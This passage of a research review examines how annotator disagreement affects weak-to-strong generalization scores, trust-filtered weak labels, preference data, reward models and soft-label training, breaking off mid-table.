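| Model | 800 clear items | 200 disputed items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 680 | 100 | 780 |
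| Strong student | 740 | 100 | 840 |
| Ceiling | 800 | 100 | 900 |

PGR is (840 − 780) / (900 − 780) = 0.50. Each model matches half of the disputed items, so these items cancel out.

But the ceiling model trained on gold labels and may have learned which side the annotators usually take when a question is vague. If it matches the gold labels on 120 of the disputed items, its total rises to 920 and PGR falls to 60/140, or 0.43. The student's answers haven't changed, and the ceiling model's new answers are no more defensible than its old ones. Something like this may happen on MNLI, where the models that Nie and colleagues tested matched the original labels more often than they matched the majority label from 100 later annotators.

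The weak supervisor has also trained on gold labels, so it may learn the same annotator habits as the ceiling. If it does and the student doesn't, PGR falls further, to 40/120, or 0.33. If the student also learns them from the weak labels, all three totals rise by 20 and PGR returns to 0.50. Part of the score therefore depends on whether the student learns annotators' habits from the weak labels.

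Luck affects the result even without such habits. The number of matches on 200 evenly split items has a standard deviation of about 7. A student that matches 107 of them gets a PGR of 0.56, and one that matches 93 gets 0.44. PGR on the clear items alone is 0.50 in all these cases, so it makes sense to report those items separately and to judge the disputed ones by a measure such as regret.

PGR can also miss a change in the student's behaviour. If the gold labels on the 200 disputed items are half "yes" and half "no", a supervisor that always answers "no" matches 100 of them. A student that also always answers "no" matches 100, as does one that answers "yes" and "no" equally often. The student could therefore copy its supervisor and answer "no" to every disputed question without changing its score.

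Burns and colleagues score each item in their language datasets against one label, even though some items are ethical questions, such as whether an excuse is valid. Some of their results may therefore contain these distortions, but they don't report contested items separately. People's preferences between chatbot responses are also often contested. That disagreement alone wouldn't explain the low PGR on the preference task, because disputed items cancel out unless the ceiling model has learned something about them that the student hasn't.

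### When is a changed label a correction?

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) distinguishes two ways a student can improve on its supervisor. Pseudolabel correction is when the student gives the right answer on items the supervisor labelled wrongly. Coverage expansion is when it does well on items the supervisor didn't label.

Their example is a crude rule for labeling film reviews and similar texts. A text with the word "incredible" counts as positive, one with "horrible" counts as negative, and the rest get no label. A student that only counts words can fit this rule perfectly and learn nothing else. But if the student starts from a good representation of whole sentences, it might label "an incredible waste of time" as negative, which would be a correction. It might also label a review that contains neither word, which would be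 coverage expansion.

Older theory didn't account for either effect. Lang and colleagues show that, in this example, one earlier bound limits the student's error on the labelled items to 4a(1 − a), where a is the rule's error rate. If the rule is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the bound on the student's error is 64 per cent.

Their explanation relies on neighbours, meaning similar inputs such as paraphrases of the same text. Suppose one review has a wrong label and its nine paraphrases have the right one. A student that answers all ten alike must contradict either one weak label or nine, and it fits the training data better by contradicting one. This works if groups of wrongly labelled items have enough correctly labelled neighbours. Let B be the wrongly labelled items and A the correctly labelled ones. For each sufficiently large group U within B that matters for the student, the condition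 is

P(N(U) | A) > c × P(U | B)

where N(U) is the set of neighbours of U and c is a constant. If U contains a tenth of the wrongly labelled items, its neighbours must include more than c tenths of the correctly labelled ones. The condition also shows why systematic errors persist. When a weak model mislabels every pair of sentences with heavy word overlap, the neighbours of a wrong label are mostly wrong too.

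The theory assumes that every item has one true label, but an ambiguous item has more than one defensible label. Suppose a weak model labels 60 of 100 similar ambiguous items "entailment" and 40 "neutral". A student that treats similar items alike will answer "entailment" on all of them. It has changed 40 labels but corrected none, because both answers were defensible. If the gold labels are evenly split and unrelated to the weak ones, both the supervisor and the student should match about 50 of them, so accuracy stays about the same. The student is more consistent than its supervisor, but its answers no longer show that readers disagree about these items.

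A contested item can also have clear neighbours with opposite labels. Nine people at a bus stop may or may not be a crowd, while thirty clearly are and three clearly aren't. A student that generalises smoothly from the clear cases still has to change its answer somewhere between three and thirty, and those cases don't determine where. On such items, "correction" can only mean agreement with a convention, and someone has to decide whether the convention is worth learning.

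### Keeping only trusted labels

Several methods from 2026 try to stop students from learning weak labels that are probably wrong. One is the trust function of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the small network that scores each weak label from the weak model's internal activations. For general-knowledge questions, they trained it on one large labelled benchmark and applied it to five others without using those benchmarks' labels. It scored a right label above a wrong one 92 per cent of the time, and 98 per cent of the labels it kept were right.

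The table compares students trained on weak labels chosen by trust score, on the same number of weak labels chosen without one, or on gold labels. The weak supervisor had 1.7 billion parameters in the mathematics test and 0.6 billion in the other two tests.

| Task and student | Before training | Unfiltered weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
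| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 10.9% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the student's accuracy before training, whereas PGR measures it from the supervisor's accuracy. On general knowledge, their measure gives 87 per cent recovery for unfiltered labels and 101 per cent for trusted ones. The supervisor scored 52.6 per cent, so the PGR formula would give 0.97 and 1.00, and 0.78 for the student before any training. The apparent size of the filter's contribution therefore depends largely on the choice of baseline.

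Even an ideal trust function could not distinguish an ambiguous item from a difficult one. On an evenly disputed item, either answer matches the gold label about half the time, so the correct trust score is 0.5. A kind of arithmetic problem that the weak model gets right half the time should also score 0.5. In one test, the researchers set a limit of 10 per cent on wrong labels, which led to a threshold of 0.895 and kept 16.1 per cent of the weak labels. That threshold would discard both items.

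The chess dataset accepts only one best move per puzzle, but 4.7 per cent of the labels that the filter kept were other moves, some of them defensible alternatives. The chess engine Stockfish often rated these moves higher than the official ones, and 66 per cent of them led to a winning mate. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced them with the official moves, the largest student's accuracy fell slightly, from 44.1 to 43.6 per cent. Strong moves usually match the official answer, so the activations for these alternatives presumably resembled those for other right answers, which allowed the filter to keep them. On an evenly disputed item, a match with the official answer is a matter of chance, so there is no comparable pattern to learn.

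### Agreement among weak labellers

A researcher can also look at whether different weak labellers agree. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) does this for single steps in a model's reasoning about biology, for example about whether suppressing one gene affects another. Experts are too expensive to check many such steps, so one language model judged each step under three different prompts, and three smaller models repeatedly continued the reasoning from that step. A smaller model counted as judging the step correct if enough of its continuations reached the known final answer. The majority of all these verdicts became the step's label.

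If p is the share of verdicts that call a step correct, its agreement score is

1 − p(1 − p)

The score is 1 when the verdicts are unanimous and 0.75 when they are evenly split. Chan and colleagues also average this score over the 20 most similar steps. Steps then fall into four groups, depending on whether agreement is high or low for the step itself and for its neighbours.

A model was trained on the labels to pick the best of eight attempts at a question, then tested on a type of cell absent from its training data. Training on all 351,000 chains of reasoning gave an average F1 of 64.0. Training on about 100,000 chains, selected to represent the four groups more evenly, gave about 64.5. Training only on steps where both the verdicts and the neighbours' verdicts agreed used 62 per cent of the step labels and gave about 64. Adding steps where the verdicts were divided but the neighbours'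 verdicts agreed improved the result.

Steps with divided verdicts and divided neighbours were the least reliable, but including them sometimes helped. Chan and colleagues suggest that a minority of these steps are hard rather than wrong. Their scores can't confirm this, because p(1 − p) is the same whether labellers are split over an ambiguous, difficult or badly written step. The neighbour score can't confirm it either, because it ignores which label the neighbours received. Ten neighbours that everyone calls correct and ten that everyone calls incorrect would give a perfect score.

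High agreement doesn't prove that a label is right either. Several verdicts come from one model under different prompts, and all the labellers had access to the true final answer, so they could share mistakes. The method has an advantage over a strict filter because its balanced selection deliberately keeps some disputed steps. But each disputed step still carries a single majority label, so the student's training data doesn't show that the labellers disagreed.

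### Choosing a supervisor by what the student inherits

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, compare whole supervisors instead of single labels. They show mathematically that the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one to learn from. In the simplest case they study, part of a supervisor's error has a form that the student can represent, and the student inherits it. The rest has a form that the student can't represent, so training filters it out. For squared error,

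supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = floor + inherited part

Suppose the floor, which is the error the student would have with perfect labels, is zero. Supervisor A's error has an inherited part of 1 and a filtered part of 9, while supervisor B's has an inherited part of 4 and a filtered part of 1. B's total error is half of A's, 5 against 10, but B's student has an error of 4 and A's student has an error of 1. Li and Cai's own example compares two situations. The supervisors' average error is 5 in both situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

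In simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure. Burns and colleagues observed this pattern in their experiments, where labels with the same error rate produced very different students.

You can't tell from unlabelled data which supervisor is better. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the inputs, the weak labels and the trained students are all identical, but the best weighting of the supervisors is reversed. Telling them apart requires some clean labels, which they call anchors. The number needed can be small, because the extra error from imperfect weights shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of anchors and d measures how many differences between the candidate students remain unresolved. With four supervisors, d is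 at most 3.

This approach could treat ambiguous items differently from wrong labels, depending on where the anchor labels come from. Its mathematical target is the average label for an item. If each anchor label comes from one randomly chosen annotator, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the target is the share of annotators who say "yes". A supervisor that answers "yes" where everyone says "no" then has a squared error of 1, but on an evenly divided item its squared error is 0.25 whichever answer it gives. If the anchors carry majority labels instead, half of its answers on evenly divided items have a squared error of 1, the same as a wrong label.

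Even with suitable anchors, the result is a set of weights for the supervisors, which doesn't identify the ambiguous items. The theory also covers only students whose predictions are a linear function of their training labels, so it doesn't apply to fine-tuning a whole language model. All of Li and Cai's experiments are simulations.

### What the student loses when a filter discards both

A perfect filter of the usual kind, applied to the 1,000 items in the earlier example, would remove the 200 disputed items and the 120 clear items that the weak model got wrong. It would keep the 680 clear items with correct labels. After training, the student would still have to answer questions of the kinds that were removed.

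Leaving difficult items out of training deprives a model of practice on them. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers, performance on hard puzzles stayed the same or fell slightly. On several language tasks, accuracy generally rose as the researchers included harder training items. The researchers also tried keeping only the 5 to 20 per cent of weak labels in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were about 60 per cent accurate, but the benefit disappeared at 70 or 80 per cent.

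The trust function also tends to select easier chess puzzles, yet its students did well. To test whether the easier puzzles were the reason, Uzunoğlu and colleagues drew random puzzles with the same spread of difficulty. This selection raised the accuracy of a student with 1.7 billion parameters from 22.1 to 24.8 per cent, close to the 25.4 per cent it reached with the trust function. It lowered the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter student from 38.1 to 35.9 per cent. Easier puzzles may therefore suit small students better than large ones.

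The student loses any indication that people disagree about ambiguous items. It will still apply what it learned from clear items to disputed ones, without having seen a training example in which a divided answer was right. It may then become overconfident on them, as Li and Michael's model did after training on Adversarial NLI alone.

The discarded items may also share a subject. If people disagree mainly about comments on politics, a filter that removes items with disputed labels removes many of the political comments from the training data. How the student handles such comments then depends on what it learned elsewhere. Uzunoğlu and colleagues call for research into a related question, whether trust filtering suppresses particular demographic or ideological viewpoints.

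The alternative is to keep ambiguous items and change their labels. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that where uncertainty is genuine, the distribution of annotators' labels is the correct training target and not just an approximation to one. Burns and colleagues trained their students on a weak model's probabilities in the language tasks, but these are no substitute for the annotators' distribution, because a 0.5 from a weak model may only mean that the item was too hard for it.

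### Scoring the student against people's votes

No published weak-to-strong experiment appears to have scored its student against human label distributions. Studies that use this kind of score tend to compare ways of training directly on people's labels. For instance, *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) reports that KL divergence from the annotators' labels was 0.36 for models trained on soft labels and 0.47 for models trained with label smoothing.

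The missing experiment wouldn't need new data. A researcher could train the ceiling model on the vote shares for some of the ChaosNLI items and test all three models on the rest. If D is a model's average distance from the human shares, the counterpart of PGR is

(D_weak − D_student) / (D_weak − D_ceiling)

Unlike accuracy, this score would distinguish a student that barely prefers "entailment" on the parachute item from one that is almost certain of it.

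Burns and colleagues' mixed target would be a good first candidate for such a test. It produced their largest accuracy gains on language tasks by making students more confident in their own answers. That confidence should help on clear items that the supervisor got wrong, but on ambiguous items it could leave the student's predictions further from people's votes than the weak labels were.

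## Should disagreement be resolved or kept?

Training a model on the share of annotators who chose each label only makes sense if their disagreement is worth learning. Some researchers regard most disagreement as noise to be averaged out or settled by an adjudicator. Others see it as a sign that the instructions are unclear and need a better rule. Still others think it carries information, or has value in itself, and should stay in the data.

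### Averaging and adjudication

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, define noise as unwanted variation that obscures an item's true label. To remove noise, researchers take a majority vote, have annotators discuss disputed items, bring in a tie-breaker, or drop items with low agreement. These methods assume that each item has one answer and that annotators are all trying to find it. Kraus and Kroll accept this assumption for questions such as how often the name "Susan" occurs in a document, where one person's count of six can be discarded if everyone else counts seven.

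The main objection is that averaging hides minority views when the question is less factual. Suppose a fifth of annotators belong to a group that a post insults. If 90 per cent of them find the post hateful, but only 10 per cent of everyone else does, the overall share is 26 per cent. A majority of five randomly chosen annotators would call the post hateful about 11 per cent of the time, and a majority of 100 almost never would. Adding annotators therefore makes the majority label less likely to reflect the insulted group's view.

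*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, describes a case in which community members flagged more Twitter posts from vulnerable people in Chicago as aggressive than student annotators did. A pool made up mostly of students would have outvoted the community members. Munir and colleagues also argue that some agreement comes from the terms of employment. Crowd workers report that they can lose pay for departing from the expected answer, which gives them a reason to guess what the employer wants.

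Asking an expert to adjudicate can introduce a different bias. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, had medical experts and crowd workers label the relation a sentence expresses between two medical terms. One sentence mentioned the physician who first identified the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. The experts marked haemophilia as the cause because they knew it was, although the sentence only mentions a relationship. The crowd read more literally and marked no relation. Over the whole task, the two groups were about equally accurate (0.81 for the crowd and 0.79 for the experts).

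Defenders of averaging can reply that a moderation system has to either remove a comment or leave it up, and either decision will go against somebody. They can also choose whose votes to count. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, mention a project that asked women journalists to label harassment aimed at them. Choosing annotators this way answers much of the objection to averaging, but the majority label then represents the opinion of a chosen group rather than an estimate of a fact that any careful annotator could have found.

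### Clearer rules

On the second view, attentive annotators disagree mainly because nobody has told them how to decide. Agreement on the same texts rose sharply after the codebook for Cold War deliberations was revised to make the rules clearer, which supports this view. Researchers who take this view respond to each disagreement by retraining annotators or rewriting the guidelines.

Agreement can rise while the labels stop measuring what the researchers wanted to know. Aroyo and Welty cite 2002 guidelines that required annotators to assume that geographic relations don't change. In one sentence, Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital". Annotators following this rule had to mark her as located in the capital, although the sentence suggests that she had left it.

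Kraus and Kroll retell a similar story about researchers who classified television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers focused on getting annotators to agree, and ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series with plenty of fighting, although few viewers would have grouped the two together.

Whether this was a failure depends on what the labels were for. If the researchers had only wanted to count how often somebody gets hurt on screen, the two programmes might well belong together. But they wanted categories that meant something to viewers, and the rule was wrong for that purpose. Röttger and colleagues defend written rules because outsiders can read and challenge them, which is harder with assumptions that annotators never write down. But high agreement between annotators can't show that a rule suits its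 purpose. Researchers could check that separately by comparing the rule's labels with the opinions of people who haven't read it.

### One post, two questions

Röttger and colleagues argue that dataset creators should decide before labelling starts whether annotators will apply the creators' rule (prescriptive labelling) or give their own views (descriptive labelling). A company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive ones.

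Suppose 20 annotators label an invented post, "Londoners who buy holiday homes here are parasites," under each approach, and four of them choose "hateful" both times. The prescriptive guidelines define hate speech as abuse aimed at listed groups, such as women, and Londoners aren't on the list.

| | Prescriptive | Descriptive |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? |
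| Sixteen "not hateful" labels | Correct | Sixteen people's opinions |
| Four "hateful" labels | Errors, and perhaps a sign that the guidelines are unclear | Evidence that about a fifth of this population finds the post hateful |
| Result for training | "Not hateful" | 80% "not hateful", 20% "hateful" |

Under the rule, the vote count doesn't matter. If 16 of the 20 annotators had chosen "hateful", all 16 would have been wrong. A descriptive label is an error only if it doesn't reflect the annotator's own view, for example because they misclicked or guessed what other people would think. The descriptive share is also only an estimate, with a standard error of about nine percentage points for 20 votes.

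Röttger and colleagues tested both approaches on 200 Twitter posts on which earlier annotators had split two to one. They randomly assigned 60 crowd workers to three groups of 20. One group gave personal views, one applied detailed criteria, and one answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition of hate speech.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
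| Apply detailed criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The detailed criteria removed most of the disagreement, but the short definition did not visibly reduce it. The people who received the short definition seem to have relied on their own opinions, since they disagreed about much the same posts as the group giving personal views. A brief definition can therefore make a dataset look prescriptive when its labels only record the opinions of a few annotators.

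The result is also evidence against Aroyo and Welty's claim that crowd workers won't read long guidelines, although these workers earned at least £16 an hour, well above the London living wage. It shows only that people could apply the criteria consistently, not that the criteria were a good definition of hate speech.

Labels are hard to interpret when dataset creators don't choose between resolving disagreement and keeping it. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 datasets of abusive language and found two that didn't clearly follow either approach. One of them gave annotators 11 detailed criteria for hate speech, but a criterion could depend on whether a hashtag was "problematic". If two annotators disagree about such a post, one may have misapplied the criteria, or they may simply have different opinions about the hashtag, so the labels are a poor guide both to what the criteria require and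 to public opinion.

### Keeping every vote

Aroyo and Welty see disagreement as a measurement of the text and the categories. In one of their example sentences, antibiotics are the first-line treatment for typhus, and every annotator chose the relation "treats". In another, antibiotics were in short supply during the Second World War, so people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. Annotators split mainly between "treats" and "prevents" there, because the role of antibiotics is only implied. A majority label would have made the two sentences look equally clear.

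Disagreement across many sentences can also expose badly chosen categories. Neither experts nor crowd workers could reliably tell whether a sentence expressed "cause" or "side effect". In an experiment with 16 medical relations, the most popular answer was "other", which suggests that the list didn't suit the texts. Aroyo and Welty needed about 15 to 20 workers per sentence before the pattern of answers stopped changing, so the usual three or five votes would give a much rougher estimate of that pattern.

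Plank, who introduced the term human label variation, also treats it as a useful signal that matters for data, modelling and evaluation. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, go further and call it an end in itself, because annotators' labels are one way that people's differing values enter AI systems. Researchers could discard a merely useful signal whenever it didn't improve the model, but if disagreement has value in itself, they should keep it even when it costs money and brings no gain in accuracy.

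Xu and colleagues present an argument without new experiments, and it is more convincing for some tasks than for others. Deciding whether an insult is hateful can favour one group's values over another's. But one of their own examples is the NLI item about whether advances in electronics come in waves. That dispute is about what the words cover, and it's hard to see how settling it by convention would harm any human value. Keeping the votes also does little for pluralism if the annotators are all alike, so Xu and colleagues recommend recruiting them as carefully as survey respondents.

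Kraus and Kroll object that keeping every label also keeps the mistakes. Xu and colleagues agree that errors should be removed, but concede that separating them from valid variation is still difficult, as the VariErr results showed. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that appealing to a task's subjectivity is circular, because people conclude that a task is subjective when annotators disagree, and then use its subjectivity to explain why the disagreement is legitimate.

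Aroyo and Welty respond by removing careless annotators instead of unusual labels. They compare each worker's answers with those of the rest of the crowd and with those of every other worker individually. They classify a worker as low-quality if that person consistently disagrees with the crowd and doesn't generally agree with anyone else. They exclude the least clear sentences from the calculation, so workers aren't penalized for getting a confusing batch.

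This protects a minority as long as it has several members in the annotator pool. But a community's only annotator could still look careless, and a good annotator's occasional mistakes stay in the data, so the reply only partly answers the objection.

A dataset that keeps every annotator's vote can still produce a single majority label later. Xu and colleagues compare the problem to a court, which issues one binding ruling by majority but also publishes the dissenting opinions. Nobody can recover the votes from the majority label alone, so there is little reason to discard them once somebody has paid for them. Collecting enough votes is the expensive part. Röttger and colleagues mention a toxicity study that recruited 641 annotators but covered only 15 texts.

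Kraus and Kroll used a small poll of this kind to choose between two filters for a company's chatbot. The stricter filter blocked 988 questions that the other let through. They took 50 of these and asked 80 people who resembled the chatbot's users whether each question called for a subjective or value-based answer. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21, but most answers leaned towards yes, so Kraus and Kroll chose the stricter filter. The poll has the same weakness as the television study, because people can think a question calls for an opinion without wanting the chatbot to refuse it.

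### Preferences between chatbot responses

A single right answer is least plausible in preference data. To train chatbots, developers show annotators two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. The choice depends largely on what the annotator wants. For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discussed the relevant factors in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person.

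That example comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of the individual votes behind two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless nobody had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39 per cent of pairs were diverging, compared with 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. The paper's headline figure of over 30 per cent is correct for the two datasets combined (about 31 per cent), but not for HelpSteer2 alone.

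Annotators' mistakes also cause disagreement, so these rates don't prove that people have different tastes. If four annotators all had the same preference but each picked the wrong response 10 per cent of the time, 34 per cent of pairs would still contain a disagreement. The reasons for disagreements are therefore more informative than their number. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of diverging pairs by hand and assigned each pair one or more causes. The table shows the most common causes.

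| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
| Faults in a response, such as false claims | 14% | 24% |

The original study concludes that matters such as detail, complexity or an unclear prompt influenced over 75 per cent of the disagreements. Xu and colleagues restate this as fewer than 25 per cent being due to pure annotation error, but the study doesn't measure that. A disagreement can have several causes, so an annotation error may have contributed to one that also involves style. The remaining disagreements aren't necessarily annotation errors either.

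The row for faults covers mistakes in the chatbot's responses that some annotators missed or minded less than others did, so it doesn't count annotation errors either. An annotator who overlooks a false claim has made an error, but one who notices it and still prefers that response may not have. None of the categories covers misclicks or misread instructions. The researchers also used their own judgement to assign the causes, and they agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 for one dataset and 0.58 for the other. The study gives good reason to think that taste and unclear prompts play a part in most of the disagreements, but how many come from error alone remains unknown.

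Some parts of a preference judgement can still follow a rule. A developer may have a policy on which dangerous requests a chatbot should refuse, and whether a claim is false doesn't depend on whether annotators mind it. Prescriptive labels suit these questions, while descriptive labels suit questions of length and style. A single overall preference combines both kinds of question, so a vote for the longer answer could reflect its accuracy or just its length.

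Asking annotators to choose one of two responses also loses information. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues argue that this format misses users' broader preferences, because some prompts have several correct answers and some responses are hard to tell apart. When annotators must choose, an even split can reflect either indifference or strong preferences on both sides. Xu and colleagues don't count indifference as human label variation, since indifferent annotators share the same attitude.

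### What a reward model learns from one forced label

Developers use preference data to train a reward model, which gives each response a score. They then train the chatbot to write responses that score highly. In the standard Bradley–Terry method, the scores r_A and r_B imply a probability that a person prefers response A:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If three of four annotators prefer A, a dataset that keeps only the majority label records "A", as it would if all four had agreed. Training on that single label pushes the model towards certainty by widening the gap between the two options' scores. If the dataset keeps all four votes, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.75, which corresponds to a score gap of log 3, or about 1.1.

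Zhang and colleagues trained models both ways, starting from Llama 3 8B. The table shows the average probability each model gave to the response it scored higher, on MultiPref pairs it hadn't seen in training.

| Type of pair | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every vote |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Preferences diverged | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 |

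The model trained on majority labels was as confident about disputed pairs as about agreed ones. Training on every vote made the model less confident overall, but its confidence was still nearly the same for both kinds of pairs. On HelpSteer2, both versions were only 0.03 to 0.04 less confident about disputed pairs.

Keeping the votes doesn't help much if the model can't represent them. A Bradley–Terry model gives each response one score, and two equal scores can mean that everybody is indifferent or people are deeply divided. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model that predicts the mean and variance of each response's reward. It treats a difference in reward of less than 0.5 as a tie and a difference of at least 1.5 as a strong preference. If the difference has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, about 90 per cent of people should call the pair a tie. With a standard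 deviation of 2, only about 20 per cent should, and about 45 per cent should have a strong preference, split evenly between the two responses.

On MultiPref, representing disagreement didn't reduce accuracy. This model and the standard one both predicted individual preferences correctly 66 per cent of the time. This model was better at finding disputed pairs, though it still missed many. Given one disputed pair and one agreed pair chosen at random, it ranked the disputed pair as more divisive 62 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the standard model and 50 per cent for guessing.

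Ordinary training risks turning a narrow majority's preference into a rule for everyone. If 55 per cent of people prefer detailed answers to a certain kind of question, majority labels could teach the reward model to score detailed answers higher every time. A chatbot trained on those scores would also give detailed answers to the other 45 per cent.

Automatic evaluation has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues found that a language model acting as a judge picked a winner in 74 per cent of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators diverged and 73 per cent of those on which they agreed. They also identified the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests. In 21 of these, the dispute was over whether to comply, and the benchmark's judge always preferred the response that did, so a developer who had chosen a cautious policy would lose points on all 21.

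Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. This has the same effect as the older habit of dropping items with low agreement, but their reason is that the judge unfairly penalises a legitimate policy. Removing these prompts makes comparisons between chatbots fairer, but the benchmark then can't measure how a chatbot handles requests on which its users disagree. Developers would need a separate test for that, with a score that doesn't depend on naming one winner.

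## How should a small trusted set be built and used?

A trusted set is small, so researchers can collect several careful labels for each item. Before they do, they have to decide what to record when careful people still disagree about an item. That choice affects both what a model learns from the item in training and how the model's answer is scored in a test.

### Six ways to record a disputed item

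In the table, pᵢ is the probability that the model gives label i, and qᵢ is the share of annotators who chose it.

| Format | Training loss for one item | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label y | −log p_y | A few votes per item | The model becomes too certain |
| Exclusion | None | Votes on items that nobody then uses | The model gets no practice on the kinds of items people dispute |
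| Soft label | −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ | Many votes per item | Annotators' mistakes become part of the target |
| Accepted set S | −log (sum of pᵢ over the labels in S) | A judgement on every possible label | The model can favour one accepted label every time without penalty |
| "Disputed" mark d | −log p_d, with d as an extra class | Votes and a cut-off | Ambiguous and difficult items get the same mark |
| One label yₐ per annotator a | −Σₐ log pₐ(yₐ), with a separate prediction pₐ for each person | Many items from every annotator | Poor predictions for people who labelled few items |

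Each way of labeling contested items also has its own test score. With majority labels, researchers measure ordinary accuracy, and if they exclude contested items, they measure accuracy on the rest. For soft labels, the score is a distance between the model's probabilities and the vote shares. With an accepted set S, any answer in S counts as right. With a "disputed" mark, researchers can check how many disputed items the model flags, and with one label per annotator, they can score the model's predictions for each person.

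A set of accepted labels suits the parachute item, where both "entailment" and "neutral" are defensible but "contradiction" isn't. The loss is zero whether the model splits its probability evenly between the two accepted labels or puts all of it on one. Vote shares alone are a poor way to choose the set, so reviewers have to check each label against the text and the instructions. For example, a rule that accepts any label with at least 20 per cent of the votes would accept the mistaken "entailment" on the item about Nur Jahan's father.

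A "disputed" mark is simple to use, but researchers can't assign it reliably from a few votes. Suppose they collect five votes per item and mark every three-to-two split as disputed. They would miss 42 per cent of the items on which the population divides 60 to 40, and wrongly mark 8 per cent of those on which it divides 90 to 10. The mark also doesn't distinguish a 50–50 split from a 75–25 one. Gruber and colleagues describe early work that used disagreement to let classifiers abstain on hard items, a similar idea with the same limitation.

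The safest choice is to store every vote with an anonymous identifier for the annotator. Researchers can later use those votes to calculate a majority label, a soft label or a "disputed" mark, or to exclude the item. But forced choices can't reveal every label an annotator would accept, so researchers need to ask about this accepted set separately.

### What a model learns from 60/40 items

Suppose a model is trained on many similar yes-or-no items, and 60 per cent of people would answer "yes" to each. Let p be the model's probability of "yes". If every item is labelled with the true majority answer, "yes", the loss on each item is −log p, which keeps falling until p reaches 1.

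If each item instead carries the answer of one randomly chosen person, 60 per cent of the labels are "yes" and 40 per cent are "no". The average loss is

L(p) = −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

The slope of the average loss is −0.6/p + 0.4/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.6. A soft label of 60 per cent "yes" gives the same formula for every item, so it also leads to p = 0.6. When people really are divided, a near-certain prediction has a higher average loss. Measured against fresh votes, the loss is 0.97 bits at p = 0.6 and 2.67 bits at p = 0.99.

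Collecting more votes makes the problem worse if researchers keep only the majority. The share of "yes" labels rises from 60 per cent with one vote per item to about 68 per cent with a majority of five votes and about 98 per cent with a majority of 100. The labels match the most popular answer more often, but they give a model trained on them less evidence that people disagree.

*Same Target, Different Basins* compares soft labels with a method that draws a new label for each item at the start of every pass through the training data. Suppose an item's soft label gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, and the model currently gives it 0.7. The soft label lowers the model's score for "yes" in proportion to the difference, 0.1. A sampled "yes", drawn 60 per cent of the time, raises the score in proportion to 0.3, and a sampled "no" lowers it in proportion to 0.7. The average is a decrease of 0.4 ×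 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.1, the same as with the soft label, but the individual updates are noisier.

This works only if the labels vary, either between passes or across similar items. If an unusual item keeps the same randomly chosen label and the model memorises it, the model will predict one annotator's answer with certainty. Another method in the same paper avoids this problem and some of the noise by cycling through the real votes in shuffled order. For an item with three "yes" votes and two "no" votes, the model trains on each vote once every five passes.

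### The evidence on soft labels

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues ran the best-known early test in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). They introduced CIFAR-10H, which contains 511,400 human judgements of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10, about 51 per image. They then trained eight kinds of image network on these photographs, once with each image's vote shares as labels and once with the original single labels.

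Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5 to 84.5 per cent on other CIFAR-10 images. On a set of less similar images, in which a zebra might count as a horse, accuracy rose from 49.4 to 51.4 per cent. The networks were also much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

The researchers also fine-tuned existing networks on several kinds of label. For three of these kinds, the table gives the cross-entropy between the networks' predictions and people's votes (lower is better).

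| Labels used for fine-tuning | VGG | DenseNet | PyramidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
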